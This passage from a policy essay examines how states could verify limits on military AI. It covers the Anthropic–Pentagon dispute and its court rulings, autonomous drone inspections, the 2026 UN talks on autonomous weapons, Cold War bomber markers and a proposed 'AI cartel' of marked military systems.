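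The courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two statutes. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion 2–1 under the second statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the first statute requires an "adversary" who engages in sabotage or subversion, while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

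### Whether company terms could reassure a rival

If Chinese officials had relied on Anthropic's commercial policy to judge what the American armed forces were doing with Claude, they would have been misled, because defence users had different terms. The defence terms would have done little to reassure them, since they allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations against foreign countries, and one of the two remaining bans protected only Americans. The other, on lethal autonomous warfare, was the only major restriction that might have mattered to China.

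Anthropic could not have told them whether the Pentagon was obeying that ban. The district court found that the terms were "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. This helped Anthropic in court, where the government had claimed that the company might disable Claude during a war. But it also means that Anthropic could give a foreign government little assurance about how the Pentagon used Claude. The same is usually true of other companies that cannot interfere with an army's use of their models.

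Even a company that could enforce its terms would be only one supplier. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their restrictions for government users in unclassified settings, while Anthropic had not. OpenAI's later agreement for classified work permitted all lawful purposes but also included the company's own red lines. To conclude that American forces were not using AI for a particular purpose, China would have to know every supplier's terms and whether the Pentagon was also using open models.

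Anthropic's refusal was credible evidence of its own intentions because it was costly. The company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But a rival state needs to know the government's intentions, and the dispute made the government look less restrained, because it showed that the Pentagon was unwilling to accept a private company's limits on the use of AI in war. This does not prove that the Pentagon planned to use Claude in autonomous weapons, since officials presented the demand as a matter of principle. Still, a foreign government planning for the worst would probably not rely on that explanation.

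Restrictions built into the weights would be better evidence, because inspectors could test for them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority considered this training a reasonable ground for the Pentagon's fears. The majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. The ruling gives companies that want American defence contracts a reason to avoid such restrictions. A government that had signed a treaty might ask for the restrictions itself, but they would then be evidence of the government's policy, and it could order another version of the model without them.

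Foreign governments could learn more about Claude's military use from the lawsuit than from the terms. They could read when the Pentagon adopted the model, how Anthropic had changed its monitoring and what the two sides had argued about in private emails. This transparency was accidental, and an arms control agreement could not rely on it, because it depended on a company willing to sue its own government and on courts that publish their findings.

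### Hickey's conversion ratio

Company terms are one barrier between a civilian advance and its military use. Others include unreliable models, slow security approval and staff who don't know how to use the software. Hickey's conversion ratio measures the combined effect of these barriers by dividing the military gain (y) by the civilian gain (x).

Suppose that a new model lets analysts in private companies do 20 per cent more work. An intelligence agency buys the same model, but only a quarter of its analysts have access, and they trust it with only 40 per cent of their work. If the model helps with that work as much as it helps the companies, the agency's output rises by 20 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2 per cent. Two years later, most of its analysts have access and trust the model with more of their work.

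| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian gain, x | 20% | 20% |
| Analysts with access | 25% | 90% |
| Share of their work the model can do | 40% | 80% |
| Military gain, y | 2% | 14.4% |
| Conversion ratio, y/x | 0.1 | 0.72 |

The ratio has risen sevenfold although the civilian gain is the same. A rival that followed only published test scores would have missed the change. Nobody has a single measure of military capability, so the ratio is more useful for examining what limits conversion than for calculating an exact value.

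### Whether the ratio is still low

Hickey judged the ratio to be low in 2024, citing the models' unreliability and the fact that AI companies earned most of their money from civilians. By contrast, Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, had received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the armed forces and NASA, so its products suited military needs from the start. Revenue is a weaker guide to the military usefulness of general-purpose models. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, far less than the billions the company said it could lose. Yet the company's civilian work had produced a model that the Pentagon badly wanted.

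The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that the ratio had risen by 2026, at least for office work and intelligence. At a meeting in February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. When the department decided to remove Claude, it gave its units 180 days to do so. One day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. These actions suggest that the department found Claude useful, but they do not measure how much it improved American military power.

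The ratio is probably highest for hacking, because companies and armed forces attack and defend much the same software. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, began deploying it around the middle of that month. Even allowing for earlier access, this was much faster than the 18 months Anthropic had waited for its security clearance. Later models could follow more quickly because the clearance and the working relationship already existed.

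Conversion was still slow elsewhere. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. National security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper written at OpenAI, often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's military impact depended mainly on "the assimilation process". The paper also concluded that the huge volume of text models can produce had not yet changed the foundations of national power. Hickey's judgement therefore still seems right for the armed forces as a whole, but it is out of date for hacking and probably for intelligence analysis.

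### Whether the leading developers are all American

In 2024, Hickey took some comfort in what he believed was an American monopoly on producing frontier models, because he thought the companies' restrictions would limit which armed forces could use the best ones. He recognised that open models were an exception and thought some states might fine-tune them. ChatBIT's developers had published their paper a month before his.

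His premise has since weakened, though it still partly holds. AISI found that Chinese models with public weights were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The Chinese army, like any other, no longer needs to adapt an old American model.

The premise would never have reassured China much, since the armed forces that China worries about most have the easiest access to American models. It now reassures other countries only for as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. Even if American companies enforced their terms perfectly, they might keep a new hacking ability from a foreign army for only about half a year. After that, the army could download a Chinese model with a similar ability and fine-tune it on its own computers, where no company would have logs of its use.

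## Autonomous drones and integration at deployment

An army that can run a model on its own computers can also install one in a weapon. This is deployment, the last of Hickey's four factors and the one where he expects integration to matter most. Armed drones are a good test of his expectation because armies and companies both use drones for many jobs, and software increasingly controls what a drone does in flight.

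Many armed drones are not autonomous weapons. A person operating a drone remotely can watch the video, choose the target and decide when to fire. Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Some weapons do this without AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. To verify a limit on autonomous drones, a state would have to tell armed drones from civilian ones, then find out which armed ones can attack without a person's decision.

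### How drones entered the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe begin their history of drones in June 1982, when Israel used them to gather intelligence for attacks on missile batteries in Lebanon. They divide the history at 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence.

| Attribute | 1982–2006 | 2006–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Long range, long flights and heavy payloads indicate military use | Many civilian and military drones look alike |
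| Development pathway | Separate military programmes | Armed forces use commercial innovations |
| Deployment patterns | Forward bases and special data links | Similar patrols, tracking and deliveries |
| Conversion speed | Slow, with crude results | Fast, with few changes |
| Distinguishability | High | Low |
| Military integration | High | High |
| Civilian integration | Low | High |

In the early period, there were hardly any civilian drones that could have been confused with the Predator, an American military drone introduced in 1994. A hobbyist could have attached explosives to a model aircraft, but it would have made a poor weapon. States also agreed to limit exports. In 1987, the Missile Technology Control Regime restricted exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and another export-control group adopted similar rules in 1996. Members relied on their own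 intelligence to check compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe count these rules as strong support for their theory. The support seems weaker, because the rules limited what members sold to other countries, not what they could build for themselves. It is much easier for a country to agree with fellow suppliers about exports than to let a rival inspect its own arsenal.

After 2006, drones became cheap, and companies began using them in construction, farming and deliveries. By 2012, the export regime covered only 7 per cent of drone systems. In 2017, its members rejected most American proposals to loosen the rules, but in 2020 the United States loosened its own interpretation of them. States considered new limits on drones in this period but did not agree on any.

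One weak point in the coding is its evidence on conversion. The main example is the Predator, which US agencies adapted for disaster relief and domestic surveillance by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. A state that wanted to cheat would have to do the reverse and convert civilian drones to military use. The war in Ukraine provides better evidence, since soldiers on both sides have dropped grenades from ordinary commercial quadcopters.

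A single score also hides large differences between drones. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some advanced models remained almost exclusively military. A drone the size of a light aircraft, with missiles under its wings, is still easy to recognise as military, so limits on large armed drones might be possible even if limits on small ones are not.

### What inspectors learn in a drone factory

High integration makes inspections a dangerous way to solve the detection problem. Suppose that two countries ban small armed drones but allow civilian ones, and one of them has a commercial factory that makes 20,000 drones a month. If the factory secretly diverted 2 per cent of its output to the army, the army would receive 4,800 drones a year.

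To detect a loss that small, inspectors would need something like the accounts that the IAEA keeps for uranium. They would compare the motors, batteries and circuit boards entering the factory with the drones leaving it, and trace a sample of the drones to their buyers. Even if the factory's owner were innocent, the inspectors would learn how many drones the factory could make at full capacity and which parts came from a single supplier.

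An enemy could use this information to choose bombing targets or plan sabotage. In Vaynman and Volpe's account, this disclosure problem grows as the military uses a technology more widely. If a country used drones only to watch its borders, inspecting the factory would reveal little about the rest of its forces. But if artillery units, infantry and the navy all depend on the same motors and radios, a weakness that inspectors find in one drone may exist in many others.

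Visits to military bases would create similar risks, because armies station drones alongside other equipment. An inspector counting drones at an artillery base could see how many guns were there and which were under repair. States have managed this problem for tanks and aircraft by restricting inspectors to certain places and times. But small drones fit in a van, so a country could easily keep the forbidden ones away from the places inspectors visit.

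### What outsiders can see

Even inspectors who visit the right base might not be able to tell whether a weapon is autonomous. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. Inspectors may be able to see its sensors, but not the algorithm that uses them.

| Feature of a drone | What a rival can learn from outside |
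|---|---|
| Airframe and size | Usually clear from photographs or wreckage |
| Payload | Fairly clear for large drones; on small ones, soldiers can attach it just before use |
| Range | Estimated from size, fuel or battery, and test flights |
| Numbers | Countable for large drones at airfields; very uncertain for small ones |
| Cameras and other sensors | Often visible, but useful for both navigation and targeting |
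| Whether a person or software selects the target | Rarely clear |
| Installed software version | Hidden, unless someone captures the drone and can read its memory |

A case from Libya's civil war shows how hard it can be to establish what a weapon's software did. In 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council described attacks in 2020 on the retreating forces of the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone without a human decision.

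Both descriptions could be true of the same aircraft with different software. Suppose version A follows and strikes a vehicle that an operator has marked on a screen. If the operator has not marked anything when the radio link fails, the drone flies home. Version B has the same camera, motors and explosive and works the same way, except that instead of flying home, it searches the area for anything its software classifies as a military vehicle and attacks it.

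No treaty specifically bans either version, although the laws of war apply to both. If a new rule required a person to approve each target, version A would be legal and version B would not. If a technician needed two minutes to update each drone, ten technicians could convert 3,000 drones in a ten-hour day. By comparison, a mid-sized enrichment plant would need several days to turn reactor fuel into material for a single bomb.

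An army could also install version B in advance and leave the search function switched off. Whether that breaks the rule depends on the rule's wording. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If "can" includes functions that are switched off, a drone with version B is an autonomous weapon even when a person is choosing every target. If it does not, an army could turn a permitted drone into an autonomous weapon by switching the search function on.

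The enemy may get some evidence in battle. A drone that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its radio link must be relying on onboard guidance, but it may only be following a vehicle that an operator marked earlier, as in version A. Examining a captured drone could show how that drone works, but not how the thousands of others that look like it work.

### Limiting the weapon instead of its software

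Hickey prefers to limit the platforms that carry AI. This works best for large drones and missiles, which satellites can find and inspectors can count. However, if the limit applies only to platforms with AI, inspectors still have to determine which ones have it.

Lamberth and Scharre avoid that problem by leaving AI out of the rule. States would limit features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles instead of checking which ones had nuclear warheads.

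A complete ban would require armies to give up weapons nobody objected to along with those that worry them. Lamberth and Scharre themselves argue that states resist limits on weapons of high military value. Small drones have since become one of the main weapons on both sides in Ukraine, so armies would now give up more under a complete ban than when Lamberth and Scharre wrote. The ban would also be hard to verify if soldiers could arm a commercial quadcopter in a few minutes.

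A higher size threshold would be cheaper and easier to verify, but it would exclude the small drones that prompted the rule. The 1987 export controls had this weakness. They set fairly clear limits on range and payload, but manufacturers later produced many drones that fell below those limits.

### Inspecting the software

Inspectors could instead examine the software in each weapon. This would let armies keep remotely operated drones, but it could reveal how the host's drones recognise targets, which an enemy could use to deceive the drones. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that future methods might confirm what a program does without exposing its code. They also warn that a state could install different software after the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build another missile.

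One remedy is a device in each weapon that alerts inspectors when anyone changes the software. The host would have to accept permanent monitoring of equipment it takes into battle. And if a country updated its drones' software during a crisis, perhaps only to correct a fault, its rival would receive thousands of alerts and might conclude that an attack with forbidden weapons was coming.

Another remedy is to put the permitted program into memory that nobody can rewrite, or to build it into a special chip. Inspectors could then check the part once and seal it. But the drone's owner could not repair a software fault or respond to new enemy jamming without replacing the part, which would be a serious disadvantage in a war where both sides keep changing their methods. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no second computer in the drone could take over.

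Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves the problem of updates made after an inspection. Harack and colleagues, whose Oxford report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, are also more doubtful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons than about rules for data centres. This contrast is plausible because a data centre stays in one place and needs a large power supply, while an army moves its drones, has good reason to hide them and loses many of them.

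### Rules on behaviour

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing how states use technologies in the dead zone instead of which ones they possess. A state would watch for the effects of an action and would not need to enter a factory or read code. They acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage was done.

Lamberth and Scharre give the example of uncrewed armed ships. States could agree how close such a ship may come to other vessels, and what warning signals it must give before using force. Other ships could observe whether it complied, whatever algorithm it used. In peacetime, a breach might be a dangerous approach that harmed nobody, so this kind of rule can sometimes give warning before an attack. But past compliance is weak evidence of how a ship will behave if its owner has since updated the software.

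A behaviour rule is easiest to check when it refers only to visible effects. If two states agree not to send armed drones across a line, a drone on the wrong side is a violation no matter who or what was steering it. The informal halt to anti-satellite tests in the 1980s had the same advantage. A rule that a person must approve every target is harder to check, because a destroyed vehicle looks the same whether or not anyone approved the strike.

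The history of such rules in wartime is discouraging. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Autonomous weapons would add another source of accidents, and a government whose drones hit a city because of a software fault would struggle to prove the strike was unintended.

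Rules can also fail because obeying them is too dangerous. Before the First World War, maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but on the surface its submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. A rule that drones must wait for human approval could come under similar pressure if enemy jamming regularly cut their radio links.

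Late detection can still deter violations if the other side can respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that states generally obeyed the laws of war when their opponents did, and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Rules on behaviour are therefore more useful than the late detection of violations suggests, but only where each side can tell whether the other has broken them. With autonomous weapons, an army might misjudge this and retaliate for a violation that never happened.

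### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty dates from 1980, has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, the GGE on LAWS agreed on elements of a possible instrument after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented them to a preparatory meeting a few days later. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility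 for what the weapon does.

The chair's summary mentions no inspections, data exchanges or other means for one state to check another. Each government would apply the measures he described to its own forces. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and removed important paragraphs.

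Support for a treaty had grown by then. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

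The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

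On 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners called it another delay. Some observers and former military officers want states to consider talks outside the CCW, where no single country could block a text. That might produce a stronger treaty, but probably without the countries developing the most advanced weapons.

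Legal form may matter less than either side of the dispute assumes. Lamberth and Scharre find that states have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements, and that fear of retaliation has mattered more than legal status. Clear wording has also helped. Complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules with exceptions. A requirement for human control is harder to define than a ban on a particular object.

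A treaty does not always need inspectors, either. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have none, although members must report on the destruction of their stocks. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to blind people and sets no limit on a laser's power, and it has worked so far. But armies did not rely on blinding lasers when states banned them. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that can strike targets independently are already present in some conflict zones, though not yet widely used. If armies adopt them widely during the next two years of talks, states will have more to give up and more reason to demand proof that others are complying.

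### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow principle about military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement contains no verification measures.

Verification measures would be hard to add. Lamberth and Scharre had warned the year before that an adversary would probably be unable to see whether a country was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command and control. A missile silo looks the same whether a president or a computer can order the launch. Watching behaviour would not help either, because the first visible sign of a violation might be a nuclear attack, and even that would not reveal whether a person or a computer had ordered it.

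The principle may hold anyway, because each government has its own reasons to keep its leaders in charge of its nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries would accept limits on weapons they want to use. It also allows many uses of AI before the final decision. A model analysing radar and satellite data could raise a false alarm about incoming missiles, and if a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

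## Making military AI systems recognisable by design

Inspectors would have an easier job if states built military AI systems to look different from civilian ones. The United States and the Soviet Union once did this with aircraft, and in 2025 Vaynman and Volpe proposed something similar for AI.

### Visible differences between bombers

Cruise missiles were a particular problem in the SALT II talks of the 1970s. A monograph by Huisken explains that nobody could reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead type by looking at it or monitoring its test flights. The negotiators therefore wrote rules for the aircraft that carried the missiles.

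The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, later falling to 2,250. Every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The same rule applied to aircraft of a type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Each side had to be able to check the differences by national technical means. The Soviet Union, for example, had 31 refuelling tankers of the same make as one of its bombers, and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

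White paint on the tankers would also have been visible from space, but it would not have shown whether they could drop bombs. The Soviet Union could have painted a bomber white overnight and still loaded it with bombs. An aircraft with no room for bombs cannot carry them until a factory rebuilds it, which takes time and gives the other side a chance to notice.

SALT II made an exception for existing types of heavy bomber, which needed only "externally observable differences" to show which of them carried long-range cruise missiles. According to AirVectors, an aviation website, the United States fitted its missile-carrying B-52Gs with strakelets, small extensions at the wing roots, so that satellites could recognise these aircraft. The missiles did not need the strakelets, so a B-52G without them might still have been able to carry missiles.

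### Checking the B-1

Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads, while one that carried only other nuclear weapons counted as one. The United States wanted its B-1 bombers to count as one warhead each, so it had to show that they could not carry the missiles.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) lists the features that inspectors could look for on the B-1. The aircraft had no large blade antenna on top of the fuselage. Covers sealed the joints underneath where crews would otherwise attach pylons to carry external missiles. A bulkhead between two weapons bays was still in its original position, which left the bays too small for a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

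These features were not equally convincing. The missing antenna was little more than a label, whereas the small bays physically kept the missiles out. The covers were somewhere in between, because they blocked the joints only while they stayed on. The two sides had agreed that the United States would attach them by "a process equivalent to welding", but the treaty did not define this. American crews used metal epoxy with rivets or bolts, and then painted the covers. When the United States replaced some covers, a dispute followed. It ended with the United States offering to let inspectors examine every B-1 at its home base, without counting these visits against the treaty's quota. The United States also promised to give notice of future changes and to restore the joints for nuclear cruise missiles only at a major repair facility.

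START set a procedure for moving bombers into a category with fewer warheads. The owner had to alter the bays and joints so that they could not carry the weapon, then move the aircraft to a viewing site without flying it, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*. The other side had 20 days to inspect it and could return later at short notice. In START's final year, a Russian-led team of ten spent about eight hours checking the B-1s and weapons stores at a base in Texas, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

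There was no procedure for the opposite conversion, from fewer warheads to more, because the American negotiators could think of no reason to cheat that way. A state gains nothing by pretending that a harmless bomber is dangerous. The burden of proof therefore fell on any state that claimed an aircraft was less dangerous than it looked.

### How long the differences lasted

Even a functional difference can be temporary. Under New START, the successor treaty, the United States converted 41 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. It intended them to be identifiable from the outside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but important changes were inside. A 2018 Russian letter, quoted in The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, describes how technicians removed a switch and a connection box, fitted a blocking plate and capped some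 wires. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the aircraft were incapable of using nuclear weapons.

The complaint had some basis. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that the US Air Force estimated it could restore about 30 of the bombers for $4.5 million, or $150,000 each. Congress had already authorised restoring them once the treaty expired, which it did in February 2026.

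Technicians did more to the B-1 when they later removed its remaining nuclear role. They cut out the wiring for arming nuclear weapons, modified the attachment points and destroyed the pylons, and officials quoted in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017) said the aircraft would never be nuclear-capable again. But in May 2026, Boeing said it had completed a preliminary design review of a new pylon that would use six of the attachment points to carry hypersonic missiles and other long-range weapons (Wolfe, 2026, *Boeing, USAF Conduct Preliminary Design Review of LAM Pylon for B-1B*). Functional differences give a rival time to react, and the amount of time depends on what the owner has removed.

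### The proposal for an AI cartel

In *Competition and Collusion*, a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe consider AI itself to be in the dead zone. They reject an agency modelled on the IAEA because it would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They want states to keep the weapons that contain AI recognisable, rather than limit AI itself.

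Without such a policy, they expect AI to make weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a self-steering cargo ship fitted with missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one. They also expect some conversions from civilian to military use to take hours instead of months, because they would depend more on software and data than on special equipment.

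Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one country could impose standards on the rest, since AI development is widespread and has no choke point, such as a rare material. They also think an agreement between the United States and China would be insufficient, because other states and private companies matter too. They propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would agree on technical standards for military AI, audit one another's compliance and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. Members would have to build markers into their military systems. They offer their markers as preliminary examples and leave the detailed rules to a later study.

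The table compares them with the B-1.

| Marker | Tied to what the system can do? | How the owner could evade it | Who could check it | Would it help an enemy find targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-1's small bays and sealed joints | Yes | Rebuild the bays or reopen the joints | Visiting inspectors | Hardly; the bombers and their bases were known |
| Watermark in military software | No | Leave it off | Inspectors with access to the software | Not from a distance |
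| Special chips for military AI | Only if ordinary chips cannot do the work | Use ordinary chips | Inspectors inside the building or weapon | Yes, if deliveries or equipment reveal the site |
| Isolated military networks | Partly | Run some of the work elsewhere | Inspectors on site | Yes, if the other side learns where they are |
| Explainable decisions and safety checkpoints | No | Change the software after the inspection | Testers with access to the system | It could show how a weapon chooses targets |

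### Why a watermark is weaker than a sealed joint

The proposed watermark would be a cryptographic identifier that marks a system as military. Cryptography can make it very hard to forge, but the main danger is that a state that wants to hide a military model would leave it off. The cartel would require the watermark on all defence systems and make it optional on civilian ones, so an unmarked model could be either civilian or secretly military. Developers might put the mark in the model's weights, where it would be harder to delete, but they could keep an unmarked copy.

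START avoided this problem by counting all B-1 bombers alike and requiring the United States to prove which weapons they could not carry. The equivalent rule for AI would treat every capable model as military unless its owner could show that it was unfit for military work. Hardly any general-purpose model would pass, because armies and civilian customers want the same abilities, such as planning, coding and reading images.

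The slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggest between small groups of chips are probably the closest thing to a sealed joint, because they physically prevent a large training run. However, they separate running models from training them, which doesn't distinguish military from civilian AI because armed forces and companies do both.

A START-style rule could also work for some vehicles that carry AI. States could treat every large drone as armed unless it had no attachment points under its wings and no bay big enough for a missile. An inspector could check this without reading any code. This would let the inspector tell armed drones from unarmed ones, but not whether a drone selects its own targets or is controlled by a person.

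### Hardware and safety protocols

Special hardware is a better marker than a watermark, because an army cannot change its chips as easily as its software. But the chips would be like the B-1's bays only if military models could not run on anything else, and in practice they run on the same chips as civilian models.

Armed forces already want isolated networks for security, an advantage the other markers lack. Missile silos, one of Vaynman and Volpe's precedents, lasted because armies needed them to survive an attack, and isolated networks might last for a similar reason. But isolated networks, unlike silos, cannot be seen from above, and companies also isolate their most sensitive systems.

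The proposed safety protocols include decision processes that people can follow and points at which someone can check them. Military commanders might welcome these features, and so would a hospital that wanted to know why a model had recommended a drug. If civilian developers adopted the same protocols, they would no longer distinguish military systems from civilian ones, and keeping civilian AI less transparent for the sake of arms control would be perverse. Researchers also cannot yet explain a model's decisions reliably enough to settle a dispute between states.

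All these markers work only if someone looks for them. The chapter proposes regular audits of military AI systems and monitoring of development sites. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse much the same access when the aim is to limit AI. In a footnote, they require that the cartel's rules not expose corporate information that would weaken a member's strategic position, but they do not show how an audit could meet this condition. Inspectors could examine a B-1's covers without learning how its radar worked, but looking for a marker inside software may reveal much of the software.

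### What states gain from ambiguity

Vaynman and Volpe argue that a state might want a rival to recognise its weapons because visible weapons deter, and because leading states would benefit from a competition in which deception was difficult and unnecessary. States would also keep the option of agreeing on limits later, if some weapon became too dangerous or expensive.

This fairly describes a state that is ahead and wants others to know it, but a state that is behind may prefer to keep its rival uncertain. Hiding military AI also protects it from attack. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller considers how to discourage a rival from attacking a country's AI projects before they succeed, and the editors list hiding facilities among his defensive measures. A marker identifying a military data centre would show an attacker which building to hit, although it could also help an attacker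 who wanted to spare civilian ones. Mueller warns that a state cannot both maximise its protection and reassure its rival by staying vulnerable.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that competitive states will be tempted to cheat, but they think the cartel could work if any secret lead were short and cheating brought little advantage. In particular, the first country to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most valuable work, must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, which would partly meet these conditions. But if leaders believe that a lead of even a few months could be decisive, they will have reason to hide it, even if they are wrong. The proposal is therefore most likely to work for weapons where secrecy matters least.

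### The cost of a separate military version

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces could use specialised training data and distinct algorithms, so that military AI would develop separately from civilian AI. This would be expensive for general-purpose models. A training run on 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 9 million chip-days, while a week of fine-tuning on 1,000 chips takes 7,000. An army that trained its own model from scratch would need about 1,300 times as much chip time as one that adapted a civilian model, and it would have to train a new one each time civilian models improved.

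A state could add a watermark to the civilian model or leave it off with almost no effort or sacrifice. The B-1's small bays were convincing partly because the United States gave up a real capability by keeping them small. A military AI marker would be equally convincing only if states accepted a similar loss, and a general-purpose model has few abilities that an army would willingly give up.

### Why companies might join

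The chapter gives three commercial reasons for companies to accept such rules, each with a precedent. Some customers pay more for certified goods, as they do for wood approved by the Forest Stewardship Council. Companies also fear exclusion from a market. The American chemical industry faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's system. Finally, governments can do work that companies cannot organise themselves, such as the customs checks that countries provide under the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds.

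Governments buy a great deal of AI, so they could require a marker in every defence contract, and most suppliers would probably comply. Defence ministries seem harder to persuade than companies, because they would have to want their own systems marked. In 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, which suggests that defence ministries will not readily let their suppliers constrain them. A marker would constrain them less than a ban on certain uses, but it would still reveal which systems are military, which they might prefer to keep secret.

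### States outside the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe would encourage other countries to join by having members supply military AI and security guarantees only to those that adopted the markers. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology. The group barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, when India won a disputed exemption. India still tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the restrictions raised its costs but did not prevent the tests.

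An AI cartel would have less to withhold. The chapter argues that a single power cannot control AI because the technology has no choke points, but a cartel would also need choke points to punish outsiders. Several suppliers acting together would control more of the market than one. A state that refused to join could still download a capable model with public weights and install it in its own weapons without any marker. Members could stop publishing such models but could not recall those already in circulation.

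The volume's editors call the proposal powerful and write that it moves the problem "from the technically intractable to the politically challenging". They also see the cartel as a plausible way to provide the common standards and incentives that Miles Brundage calls for in his chapter. The editors seem to underestimate the technical problem that remains. Governments could agree on a visible difference that limits what a large drone can do, but for a model on a server, engineers would still have to find a marker that an army could not simply omit, even after a political agreement.

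## Why states cooperate at some stages and compete at others

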